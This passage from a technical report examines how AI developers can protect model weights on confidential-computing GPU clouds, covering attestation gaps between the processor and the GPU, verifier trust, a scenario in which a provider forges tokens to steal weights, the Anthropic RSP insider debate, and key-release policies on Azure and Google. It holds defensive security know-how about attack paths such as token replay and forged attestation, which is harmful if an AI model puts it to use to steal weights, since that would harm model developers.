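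Next they traced six paths by which data cross between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | Protection | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Message headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
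| Unified memory, which gives processor and GPU one address space | Signed setup commands, encrypted working commands | Queue pointers and completion signals in the setup channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Signed but unencrypted commands | The commands themselves, and completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

The researchers dumped the shared memory from the host's side to examine the GSP commands. The first entry in an address table holds the table's own address, so an attacker can find the relevant structures by scanning for a page that begins with its own address. The host can't read or forge the commands, but it might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them by changing the queue positions. The researchers also logged 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of a VM and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than those of 256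 bytes or less.

These leaks expose metadata, timing and coordination signals, but not weights. The scrubbing result is the biggest problem for a developer who wants to know when weights stopped being readable. SEC2 can't encrypt its replies, so its message that an erasure is complete is unprotected, and a host that forged it might make the driver treat memory as clean too early.

The sixth path matters most because weights normally travel on it. The CUDA software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw it fetch the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions, which is consistent with NVIDIA's description of the staging buffer, but they call their account of how weights cross the bus speculation. Their study supports the general design, but readers must still rely on NVIDIA's description for this step.

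They disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper includes no reply from the company. It says that newer drivers create a separate encryption key for the scrubbing channel but don't yet use it, and suggests that NVIDIA may use it later.

### Linking the GPU to its VM

The GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but not the VM that the GPU serves. The standard measurements in the processor's evidence describe the VM and leave out the GPU. A key service that receives one valid report of each kind therefore can't determine from the signatures whether the GPU serves that VM.

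Suppose a dishonest provider runs a confidential VM on machine A, where the GPU is in ordinary mode, and keeps a properly configured H100 in machine B. The provider forwards the key service's nonce to machine B and returns B's GPU report together with A's processor quote. Both signatures are genuine and both nonces are correct. The shared nonce shows that the two chips responded to the same request, but they could be in different buildings.

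The software in the VM stops this. If the processor's measurements identify a program that collects the report from its own GPU and doesn't load weights when the check fails, the processor's quote also gives indirect assurance about the GPU. If the key service doesn't require such a program, the provider's trick works. It also works for an attacker who can forge the processor's quote and pair it with a report from any genuine GPU.

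The VM's software can make the link explicit by including the GPU's report in the 64 bytes that the processor signs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system that places the GPU report and information about the machine in this field. A full report doesn't fit into 64 bytes, so the natural way to do it is with a hash. If $R_G$ is the GPU's report, $n$ the nonce and $pk$ the VM's public key, then:

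$$\mathrm{REPORTDATA} = H(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, R_G)$$

Now nobody can swap in a different GPU report after the processor has signed. The quote shows that software in the VM had this report when it asked for the signature. That software must still confirm that the report came from the attached GPU, the one at the other end of the driver's encrypted session. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, also puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report and treats the processor as the anchor of trust. In both designs, the GPU evidence is only as reliable as the measurement of the VM's software, including the driver. The same is true of CENSUS, which requested the GPU's report over a connection tied to the processor's quote.

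### What composite attestation adds

Composite attestation checks the processor and the GPU in one procedure and returns one token. In Intel's version, software collects the processor's quote and the GPU's evidence separately. Intel's service verifies the quote, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, and puts both results in a token that Intel signs. CENSUS couldn't get this combined method to work on Google Cloud. Intel now documents it for the H100 and the Blackwell B200, with up to eight GPUs per request.

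This simplifies key release, because the key service can apply a single policy and refuse the key if any GPU fails. The sample token also includes each GPU's unique identifier, driver version and VBIOS version, so a release record that keeps the token can identify the GPUs as well as the processor's platform.

Putting both chips' results in one token does not show that the chips are connected. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU can be in a remote server, provided its driver runs there too. In the sample token, the VM supplied a nonce and a public key for the processor's quote, but nothing about the GPU. A developer who wants a stronger link between the chips has to add it.

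*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap. The Internet-Draft, written jointly by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common token format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. One field records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" as true, false or unknown. Under the draft, a key service is expected to release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is bound and trusted.

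The field is optional, however, and the draft defines what its values mean but not how a verifier should determine them. A key service should therefore refuse to release the key if the value is missing or "unknown", and establish what the verifier bases a "true" value on. A policy that checks only the summary status can also miss gaps in the verification. In the draft's sample token, which is only illustrative, the GPU receives the favourable status "affirming" even though the verifier found no reference values for its fuses and some of its firmware.

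Kostal and colleagues also assume that the set of GPUs stays the same after the VM starts and that the platform blocks anyone from plugging in another one, because the token describes only the moment when the chips produced their evidence. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so under that practice a later change would go unnoticed. The draft further assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other over links such as NVLink, which rules out the usual way of splitting a large model across several GPUs.

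### Blackwell and direct device assignment

Moving to the newer Blackwell GPUs does not by itself close the gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) still describes a TDX quote and a separate GPU report, which the relying party checks together.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) would bring a more fundamental change by letting a confidential VM admit a device into its protected environment. In the process Gu and colleagues outline, the host starts the exchange, and a trusted component on the processor's side uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and measurements. That component passes the evidence to the VM, which makes the final decision. If the VM accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly, and hardware encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link. The processor controls which devices can access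 each VM's memory.

TDISP would remove the staging buffer, and with it much of the software in which Gu and colleagues found leaks. It would also give the processor its own record of which GPU belongs to which VM, which today only the VM's software has. In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU's evidence goes to the VM, so a remote key service would still depend on the VM's software to report the pairing unless the processor's signed quote also covers the GPU. The weights would still be plaintext in GPU memory.

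According to the 2026 sources, the technology was not yet in ordinary use. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a future feature. Gu and colleagues found in the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell supported only the staging buffer. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later releases. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of its guidance for hosting proprietary models, still assigns the GPU to the VM by ordinary passthrough. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a field to distinguish the new mode from the staging buffer, and its sample token shows the staging buffer.

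NVIDIA's white paper lists TDISP support only for Blackwell GPUs, so a provider with H100s would have to replace them to use it. Until then, the developer relies on the measured software in a particular VM for assurance that a particular GPU serves that VM.

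## Who checks the evidence, and what the cloud provider controls

A confidential VM and its GPU will sign reports about any software, approved or not, so a key release record is only as reliable as the verifier that checks those reports. If the cloud provider runs the verifier, the record relies partly on the provider's claims about its own machines.

### Four attestation services

Microsoft and Google each run a verifier for machines in their own clouds. Intel and NVIDIA run verifiers that work across clouds.

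| Service | Evidence it takes | Whose reference values | What the token contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | Azure confidential VMs, TPMs, smaller Intel enclaves (SGX) | Microsoft's baseline, plus the customer's policy | Type of TEE, compliance status, measurements |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google's confidential VMs, with a field for NVIDIA devices | Google's | Claims about the VM, and about the container and GPU where they apply |
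| Intel Trust Authority | TDX, SGX, TPMs, NVIDIA GPUs | Intel's for the processor, NVIDIA's for the GPU, the customer's or Google's for VM firmware | Measurements, list of policies matched, NVIDIA's result |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | GPU reports | NVIDIA's | Overall result, each GPU's identity, versions and debug status |

Developers can write their own policies for Azure Attestation, but they can't remove it from the startup of an AMD confidential VM. Microsoft sends the VM's hardware report to the service at every boot, and the resulting token releases the keys that unlock the VM's disk and virtual TPM. A sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires only that the token show that the VM uses SEV-SNP and has the status "azure-compliant-cvm". That status is Microsoft's assessment of the platform and doesn't identify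 the program that will load the weights.

The strength of Google's tokens depends on the hardware. On VMs with plain AMD SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, the processor only encrypts memory. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, Google controls both the firmware that takes the measurements on these VMs and the virtual TPM that stores them. A key service that accepts any confidential VM on Google Cloud may therefore release a key based on measurements that no chip signed. With Intel TDX, the measurements go into registers that Google's hypervisor can't change. However, Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* warns that Google's fleet is not guaranteed to be up to date with Intel's current reference values. The token includes the date of the platform's security level, so a key service can set its own limit on how old that level can be.

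Intel presents Trust Authority as a neutral third party and says it has been free for customers of Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud since June 2025. Unless an error occurs, the service returns a signed token even if the machine matched none of the customer's policies. The key service therefore has to check the token's list of matched policies as well as its signature.

Intel's service normally depends on NVIDIA's to check GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. NVIDIA also collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU it checks, so a developer who uses the service tells NVIDIA something about where its models run.

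Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA all say they run their verifiers inside TEEs, which should stop an ordinary administrator from altering a verdict. Outsiders can check this for Microsoft because the certificate for its token-signing key contains a quote from the SGX enclave in which the verifier runs, and the quote contains a hash of that key. The key service can also compare a field in the quote called MRSIGNER with a value that customers must request from Microsoft's support staff. But a table in slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference, shows that MRSIGNER identifies whoever signed the program, so a dishonest verifier signed by Microsoft would also pass this check. Another field, MRENCLAVE, identifies the program itself.

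Intel's equivalent is an audit report for any token it has issued, with evidence that the enclaves involved matched Intel's expected policy at the time. Intel sets that policy, so the report has a similar limit. Both checks help against a rogue employee but much less against the company that signs the code.

Microsoft's Signing Transparency system is a partial answer. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), written by Azure's chief technology officer, describes how the system registers each release of a service's code in an immutable ledger that customers and auditors can inspect. If Microsoft applied it to Azure Attestation and customers required a ledger receipt, a dishonest version of the verifier would leave a trace.

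### Passport and background check

In the passport model, the VM sends the verifier's token to the key service. The key service checks the verifier's signature and does not need the evidence itself, much as a border guard checks a passport without investigating the traveller's identity.

In the background-check model, the key service itself forwards the evidence to a verifier, so it controls what evidence is required and which verifier is used. In the passport model, the VM and the key service must be configured in advance to use the same verifier, and if the key service accepts only the cloud provider's tokens, the developer can't choose a different one.

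Intel's *Attestation patterns* says that key release works the same way in both models, because in each the key service receives a token and applies its policy to it. With key services that can't read Intel's tokens, the developer needs an access broker, a separate program that checks the token, fetches the key and passes it to the VM. The broker has permission to fetch keys, so it needs as much protection as the key service.

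### If the provider's verifier signs a false token

Suppose that a provider wants the weights of a model it hosts. It starts a confidential VM with a modified loader that writes the decryption key somewhere the provider's staff can read it. The chip is genuine, and it signs evidence with the modified software's measurement $m'$ instead of the approved measurement $m$. The provider's verifier sees the mismatch but signs a token for the approved software anyway:

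$$T = \mathrm{Sign}_V(m, n, pk')$$

Here $n$ is the key service's nonce and $pk'$ is the modified VM's public key. The signature, the nonce and the measurement all pass the key service's checks. If the key service relies on this token, it encrypts the weights key with $pk'$ and sends the result.

What the developer can see depends on who held the evidence and on who judged it.

| Arrangement | At the time | Afterwards |
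|---|---|---|
| Passport, provider's verifier | The key service releases the key | The record looks normal, with no evidence to recheck |
| Background check, provider's verifier | The key service releases the key | The stored evidence contradicts the token |
| Passport, independent verifier | The VM can't get a token that satisfies the policy | The key service may never hear of the attempt |
| Background check, independent verifier | The key service refuses | The developer has a record of a failed attempt |

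The first row is the worse case because the release record contains a valid token for approved software on approved hardware, so the developer could not find the fraud by studying it. In the second row the key has also been released, but the developer holds a statement signed by the chip and a conflicting one signed by the provider. Anyone with the chip maker's certificates can confirm the conflict. The provider could still blame a bug, but it could not deny that its verifier had approved the wrong software.

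An independent verifier prevents the release under either model. The background-check model also provides evidence of what happened, if the key service stores that evidence and someone eventually rechecks it. To get past an independent verifier with forged evidence, the provider would have to forge the chip's signature.

The token format that Kostal and colleagues propose for Azure has an optional field for the complete raw evidence, which would let a developer recheck a passport-style token later. The provider couldn't fill this field with evidence from an honest VM if the evidence must include a hash of the nonce and the public key.

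All of this assumes that the provider doesn't also run the key service. If it does, it can release the key without any token and write whatever record it likes.

### Running a verifier from raw evidence

A developer doesn't need any of the cloud providers' verifiers to judge a machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends open-source tools that handle raw reports, called SEV Guest for SEV-SNP and TDX Guest for TDX. On a Google machine with TDX and an H100, the developer could proceed like this:

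1. The developer's key service sends a nonce. Software in the VM puts a hash of the nonce, its public key and the GPU's report into a TDX quote. It returns the quote with the key, the GPU's report and the boot event log, a list of everything the VM measured as it started.
2. The verifier follows the quote's certificates up to Intel's root certificate. It uses a copy of the root that the developer got from Intel, and it downloads Intel's revocation lists itself.
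3. It compares MRTD, the firmware measurement, with the firmware versions the developer has approved.
4. It replays the event log by extending a simulated register with each logged digest in order, as the TDX module does with the real one.
5. If the final value equals the register in the quote, the log's digests are the ones that the VM recorded. The verifier can then look up individual entries, such as the digest of the kernel.
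6. It checks the GPU's report with NVIDIA's local verifier, and confirms that the hash in the quote covers this report.

Google recommends established software for reading the event logs because home-made parsers have known pitfalls. Replaying the logs lets the developer write policy about one component at a time instead of listing every acceptable final value of each register.

On Azure, software reads the hardware report from the virtual TPM as part of a larger structure, whose layout Microsoft publishes. The structure has a 32-byte header, which the chip's signature doesn't cover, followed by the report itself, which is 1,184 bytes long on SEV-SNP, and a list of claims that includes the virtual TPM's public key. The verifier checks AMD's signature on the report, hashes the claims and compares the hash with the data field in the report. If they match, it can use the virtual TPM's key to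 check a second quote, which covers the operating system's boot and contains the nonce. Microsoft also issues a certificate for this key, but the developer doesn't need it because the chip's signature already covers the key.

Developers who host their own verifier still depend on the GPU maker. Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker that developers can run themselves, sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service by default, according to NVIDIA. A local GPU verifier checks the evidence itself, but it still fetches reference values and certificate revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore still has a say over which GPUs count as genuine and which firmware counts as good. That may be acceptable to a developer worried about a cloud provider, since NVIDIA doesn't operate the provider's data centres.

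### What the provider still controls

A developer that runs its own verifier doesn't have to trust the provider's verdict, and the provider can't quietly relax the policy or approve a new measurement. Google similarly says in its review of TDX with Intel that customers may delegate verification to a third party, but the decision is still theirs.

The VM still contains the provider's firmware, and switching to Intel's verifier, or to the developer's own, doesn't make the reference values for that firmware independent of the provider. Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) gives customers two ways to get these values. They can collect measurements from a VM that they know to be good or, on Google Cloud only, import the values that Google publishes. A customer on Azure who starts a VM and copies its measurement records only the firmware that Microsoft was running at the time. The customer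 can then detect later changes, but if the firmware was already malicious, the malicious version becomes the baseline.

Google signs its values, and developers can check the signature. deeglaze, who started the signing project, wanted to sign the values offline, in a secure room with a hardware security module (a device that holds keys and performs operations with them). Others vetoed this as too time-consuming. The root key is now in such a module in Google's cloud, and cheaper software keys, which Google rotates often, sign the individual values. Someone who stole one of those software keys could endorse modified firmware. A developer can limit the damage by approving specific hashes and refusing any other, even one Google has signed, until someone has looked at the new version.

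The provider also carries the evidence over its network and supplies the certificates from a cache. It can't alter either without invalidating a signature, but it can delay or block them, and it can send a request to any genuine machine it chooses. The developer's verifier can check that the chip and its measurements are valid, but not whether the chip is in the usual data centre or on a laboratory bench with probes attached, because the provider has physical custody of the chip in either case.

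### What it costs to keep a verifier running

Keeping the list of approved measurements current is probably the greatest burden. Cloud providers don't supply reference values for kernels, so developers have to collect or compute a new one each time they update the kernel. The provider decides when to change its own firmware, and if the change arrives before the developer has approved it, new VMs fail attestation and the model can't start on them. A developer who approves the update without examining it keeps the service running but gives back some of the control it had taken from the provider.

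Less strict policies reduce the work. Google suggests basing policy on the more stable registers of its virtual TPM. Intel's method allows a policy to require secure boot, which checks the kernel's signature, instead of a particular kernel hash. Both accept more software versions than an exact match does. For model weights, the exact match seems worth the extra work, because a validly signed kernel may be an old one with a known flaw.

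Checking GPU evidence also requires maintenance, because the certificates that sign NVIDIA's reference values expire. NVIDIA has announced that users of its attestation services will eventually need an account and an API key, with free access for research and development and a commercial licence for others. Developers who rely on Azure Attestation and check its enclave also have to update the MRSIGNER value they accept. Microsoft gives two months' notice before it starts using a new value and drops the old one a month later.

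### What Azure and Google allow on GPU machines

Both clouds have made confidential GPU machines generally available, and a developer can get raw evidence from either, but the clouds differ in how much that evidence depends on the provider.

Azure has one family of these machines, NCCadsH100v5, which combines AMD SEV-SNP processors with NVIDIA H100s. Operating system measurements go through a virtual TPM in Microsoft's own firmware layer. Google's machine is the a3-highgpu-1g, which combines an Intel TDX processor with an H100, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. Its kernel measurements go into the TDX registers, so Intel's hardware protects them without a virtual TPM. Google's machine gives better evidence to a developer who distrusts the provider, although Google's firmware still starts first.

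Checking the processor and GPU together is also easier on Google's machine. Intel's service for doing this assumes TDX, and Google Cloud's *Class NvidiaAttestation (0.9.0)* documents a field through which Google's own verifier can receive evidence from GPUs and from NVSwitch, the chips that link them. Microsoft doesn't list GPU reports among the evidence that Azure Attestation accepts. Kostal and colleagues propose a joint token format for Azure, but it covers TDX, which Azure's current GPU family doesn't use. A developer on Azure therefore has to check the AMD and NVIDIA reports separately and link them itself.

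The choice of key service may determine who verifies the evidence. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, Azure Key Vault releases keys only on tokens from Azure Attestation, and customers can't bring another verifier. Under those terms, a developer that wants to use its own verifier for key release on Azure would need a key service elsewhere.

### Should the provider count as a suspect?

This effort is worthwhile only if the provider might cheat. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had effectively promised to be protected even from a provider that cheats. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments about the risks of its models.

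Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 2025, required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" once a model reached a level called ASL-3. The attackers in scope included "corporate espionage teams". Habryka noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hosted Claude in ordinary data centres, apparently without the precautions of high-security government clouds. He argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access. The team could edit the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine, and Anthropic would have no reliable way to notice. A competent team could then get the weights out of memory. In support, he cited the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends protections that most data centres didn't have.

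Habryka didn't think this was likely. He put the chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. These are one person's guesses, and he offered no evidence that anyone had tried. His argument doesn't depend on them, because the policy promised protection against certain kinds of attacker and made no exception for those with little apparent motive. The large companies with the strongest motive to steal a frontier model are also those that compete in AI, including the three that host it.

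He also sketched how the incentives might change. Suppose that 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is $0.3 \times 0.1 = 3\%$ of the company's value. If getting caught costs a fraction $L$ of that value, the theft pays when

$$0.03 > 0.1\,L, \quad \text{that is, when } L < 30\%.$$

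Max Hodak argued to Habryka on Twitter that companies don't weigh such a theft as an ordinary business risk, because it would probably be a felony and executives would go to prison. Habryka cited Volkswagen, which committed fraud over its cars' emissions even though, he thought, it had less to gain.

In Anthropic's first reply, Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions for any of the named partners. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. If he is right, Habryka's argument fails at the step where the team extracts the weights. But readers had only his word for it, and as Habryka acknowledged, publishing the details could help attackers.

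Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued instead that the scenario was outside the policy. Version 2.2 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. Karnofsky thought it natural to count people at partner companies as insiders, because defending against anyone with authorised access raises the same difficulties wherever they work, and the developer already has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He also questioned whether the danger was great enough to justify the defences. At the current level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought a cloud executive stealing the weights would add little to that risk. He doubted that teams for stealing from partners existed.

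Habryka found this reading of "insider" implausible. He had asked between five and fifteen people, and none outside Anthropic shared it. He estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, whereas a reader would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy said "systems that process model weights". He doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access.

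That clarification seems to help Habryka's argument. Most executives and data-centre managers at a cloud company presumably have no authorised access to Claude's weights. They aren't sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's narrower definition, so the exclusion doesn't cover them and the commitment on corporate espionage still applies. Whether Anthropic met that commitment depends on whether such people could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult and Habryka guessed that it wouldn't be, though neither was very confident.

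Another participant made the best technical case for the providers, citing Amazon's Nitro system. Amazon designed Nitro so that no employee can access customers' data, whatever their privileges, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Someone with physical access to a server therefore can't necessarily read its data. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of breaking hardware security. Both points can be true, because a system can shut out its administrators and still be vulnerable to someone with laboratory equipment. A drawback of Nitro's attestation as evidence is that AWS itself endorses the keys that sign it, according to the FOSDEM table, so a developer who distrusts Amazon has no certificate from a separate chip maker to check.

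Anthropic has since changed its policy. Anthropic (2026) records that before May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and that version 2.2 widened this to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify the point. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Three smaller updates followed, the last being version 3.3 in May. Anthropic's summaries of these four versions do not mention insiders or cloud partners.

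A developer can work out which thefts its checks would catch, even if it can't determine how likely its partners are to steal from it. The provider's own verifier is a reasonable defence against a rogue administrator or an intruder at the provider, as long as they can't tamper with it. Those are more ordinary threats than a conspiracy of executives. If the developer does suspect executives, the provider's verifier offers little protection and the developer needs its own. The developer's verifier would catch one of the moves Habryka described, redirecting a new copy of the model to an unprotected machine, because that machine couldn't produce valid evidence. It wouldn't catch a team that sent the copy to a genuine confidential machine and attacked the hardware there.

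## How the decryption key is released

After a verifier approves a VM, the key service must send the key over a network that the host controls and withhold it from everyone else. Cryptography protects the key well in transit. Withholding it from everyone else depends on a written policy, who can edit that policy, and whose machines the key service runs on.

### The exchange, message by message

Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch an exchange in which a key service outside the TEE holds $k_W$, the key that unwraps the data encryption key $k_D$. With a nonce added, it runs like this:

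1. Software in the VM generates a temporary key pair, $pk$ and $sk$. It keeps the private key $sk$ in its own memory and opens a TLS connection to the key service.
2. The service sends a nonce $n$.
3. The VM sends $pk$, the wrapped key $E$, and evidence that contains the hash $H(n \,\|\, pk)$. In the passport model it sends a verifier's token instead of the evidence.
4. The service checks the evidence or token against its policy, unwraps $E$, and encrypts the result with the VM's public key.
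5. The VM opens the reply $R$ with $sk$ and uses $k_D$ to decrypt the stored file $C$.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

$$R = \mathrm{Enc}(pk, k_D), \qquad k_D = \mathrm{Dec}(sk, R), \qquad W = \mathrm{Dec}(k_D, C)$$

If the host could read all of this, even the messages inside the TLS connection, it would have $n$, $pk$, $E$, $R$ and $C$. To get $k_D$ from these, it would also need either $sk$, which is in memory that the processor encrypts, or $k_W$, which is in the key service. The hash prevents the host from swapping the key, and the nonce prevents it from replaying a message. Even if the service accepted a replay, only the same VM could open the reply.

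The host can still block the exchange. It could also send a false reply containing a key of its own, since anyone who knows $pk$ can encrypt with it. The VM would then load whatever weights the host had prepared for that key. The real weights would stay secret, but users would be talking to a different model. TLS prevents this if the VM's software checks the service's certificate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call interception "potentially devastating" when a missing check allows it.

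An eavesdropper can also record the exchange and try to decrypt it later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may store encrypted weights until a quantum computer or a mathematical advance lets them break the encryption. The same risk applies to $R$, which on Azure depends on RSA, because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA.

### Azure: a policy attached to the key

Microsoft's version is called Secure Key Release and is part of its key service, Azure Key Vault. The developer creates a key inside a hardware security module, marks it as exportable, and attaches a release policy. The following policy, in simplified notation, is Microsoft's own sample with a check for debugging added:

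```
anyOf
  authority: <address of an Azure Attestation endpoint>
  allOf
    x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type        = "sevsnpvm"
    x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status       = "azure-compliant-cvm"
    x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable  = false
```

The authority is the verifier whose tokens Key Vault accepts. Key Vault compares it with the issuer named in the token. The three lines under "allOf" test claims, which are individual statements in the token, and all three must match. If a claim is missing, the test fails.

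The VM also needs the release right, a permission that the developer grants separately in the vault. Azure can give each VM its own account, called a managed identity, and Microsoft advises granting that account only the release right. A request succeeds only if the account has this right and the token satisfies the policy.

The second check is weak in Microsoft's sample. Any customer's confidential VM on Azure could pass it, whatever software it runs, so key release depends almost entirely on the release right. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a stricter version that names one VM by its ID, but this still doesn't identify the software. The sample token contains the launch measurement, so a policy can require particular firmware. For the operating system, the token lists which of the virtual TPM's registers the verifier checked but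 omits their values, and it has no measurement of the program that loads the weights. Microsoft's container service allows a more specific check, because a claim holds a hash of the rules about which containers may start, and the policy can require an exact value.

Key Vault then encrypts its reply with the first suitable RSA key in the token. In the sample, this is a temporary key belonging to the virtual TPM. On most Azure confidential VMs, the virtual TPM is part of Microsoft's paravisor, so the private key that decrypts the reply is in Microsoft's firmware, although the hardware measures that firmware.

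Some other details of the design affect a developer of AI models:

- The sample releases an RSA key, which is too slow to encrypt terabytes directly and would normally serve as the wrapping key $k_W$. The VM can then unwrap every data key that the developer ever wrapped with it, without asking the vault again. A separate wrapping key for each model, or for each copy, limits the damage if one leaks.
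- The sample key also permits ordinary decryption inside the vault, and the release policy covers only release. An account with the vault's decrypt right could apparently have $E$ unwrapped with no attestation at all, so the developer should make sure that nobody has that right.
- Tokens last eight hours, and Microsoft's sample script requests one without a nonce. Key Vault may therefore release a key on evidence that is hours old. A thief who copies the token still can't open the reply.

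Setting a minimum firmware version may be awkward. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says policies can only test whether a claim equals a given value, but one of Microsoft's sample policies uses "greater" on a version number. If the grammar page is right, the developer has to list every acceptable version.

### Whose tokens does Key Vault accept?

Microsoft's pages contradict each other on whose attestation tokens Key Vault accepts. According to the overview of Secure Key Release and the page of sample policies, it accepts only tokens from Azure Attestation. The policy grammar page says that Key Vault "may work with any attestation server's tokens" if they meet certain conditions, and a later copy on Microsoft's Chinese site repeats this.

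The verifier must publish its signing keys through OpenID Connect, a common standard for login services, with a certificate from the company DigiCert. Its tokens must name the issuer and include the VM's public key in a field called "x-ms-runtime". These conditions appear to describe what the software checks, and none of them is exclusive to Microsoft's verifier. Most likely, Key Vault can technically accept other tokens but Microsoft doesn't support the practice. An ordinary third-party token would probably lack the "x-ms-runtime" field, so the developer would have to run a verifier that formats its tokens to include it. A developer should plan on using Azure Attestation unless it has tested an alternative, and Microsoft would run the vault in either case.

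Whether an Azure policy can test the GPU also depends on whether Key Vault accepts verifiers other than Azure Attestation. With Azure Attestation, the policy can test only the VM, because the sample token has no GPU claims and none of Microsoft's sample policies checks for any. The developer has to put the GPU check in the VM's software, which doesn't request the key if the GPU fails. But the policy can't identify that software on an ordinary confidential VM, so it can't enforce the check. If Key Vault accepts other verifiers, the developer's own verifier could check the GPU and add a claim with the result for the policy to test.

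The joint token format that Kostal and colleagues propose would carry both the GPU's attestation result and a temporary key for delivering secrets. They revised the draft in July 2026, but it was still an individual proposal. The sample token in the May version does not put the temporary key where Key Vault's documentation requires it, so Microsoft would have to adapt either the token or Key Vault.

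### Google: a policy attached to an account

Google Cloud keeps the policy and the key in separate services. A workload identity pool exchanges an outside credential, such as an attestation token, for a Google access token. Cloud KMS, Google's key service, checks only the access token and never receives the attestation.

Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* is a tutorial on almost exactly the present problem. One invented company owns a model and a second company runs it. The second company uses Confidential Space, Google's locked-down VM image for running a single container. The owner's pool hands out an access token only if the attestation token meets these conditions:

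| Condition | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The software name is CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE | The VM started from a Confidential Space image, which could be a debug image |
| The image has the attribute STABLE | It is a production image that Google supports |
| The container's hash matches | The exact program that may use the model |
| The container's address matches | It came from the owner's own repository |
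| The service account matches | The second company is the one running it |

This is much stricter than the Azure sample because the policy identifies the program. The tutorial tests this by having the second company try a different container, and the pool rejects the request.

In the tutorial, the protected storage bucket holds the unencrypted model. To add Cloud KMS, the owner would encrypt the weights and give the account associated with the access token permission to decrypt with a KMS key. The container would then call KMS to unwrap $k_D$ and receive the unwrapped key over its TLS connection.

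The tutorial starts its VM with plain AMD SEV, so no chip signs the measurements, and the policy doesn't check the hardware type. An owner who distrusts Google should add a condition requiring Intel TDX. This condition is easy to get wrong because Google's documentation is inconsistent. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives the value as "INTEL_TDX", but the list of token claims gives it as "GCP_INTEL_TDX".

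The pool can check claims about the GPU, which Azure's policy cannot. One claim gives the GPU's confidential mode as on, off or "DEVTOOLS", the debugging mode that disables protections. Google says this claim "attests to the GPU driver only, not the entire GPU device". Other claims give the GPU's model, driver version, VBIOS version and unique identifier. But Confidential Space supports only one H100 per VM, which is far too small for the largest models.

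Google's access token also works for whoever holds it. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) demonstrated this in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, a review by NCC Group for Google. They built containers that leaked their own attestation token, copied the token to a computer outside Google Cloud, and exchanged it there for a valid access token with about 51 minutes left before it expired. They noted that in one of Google's standard setups, such a token could give access to an account that is allowed to decrypt with the users' KMS keys.

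They rated the finding as informational because an attacker must first extract a token from a production VM, and approved software isn't supposed to leak one. They recommended that Google accept a token only from the IP address of the VM it was issued to. Azure's design doesn't have this weakness because Key Vault encrypts the reply to a key named in the token. A developer can get the same protection on Google Cloud by running its own key service, which can encrypt its reply to the VM's temporary key.

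### Key managers outside the provider

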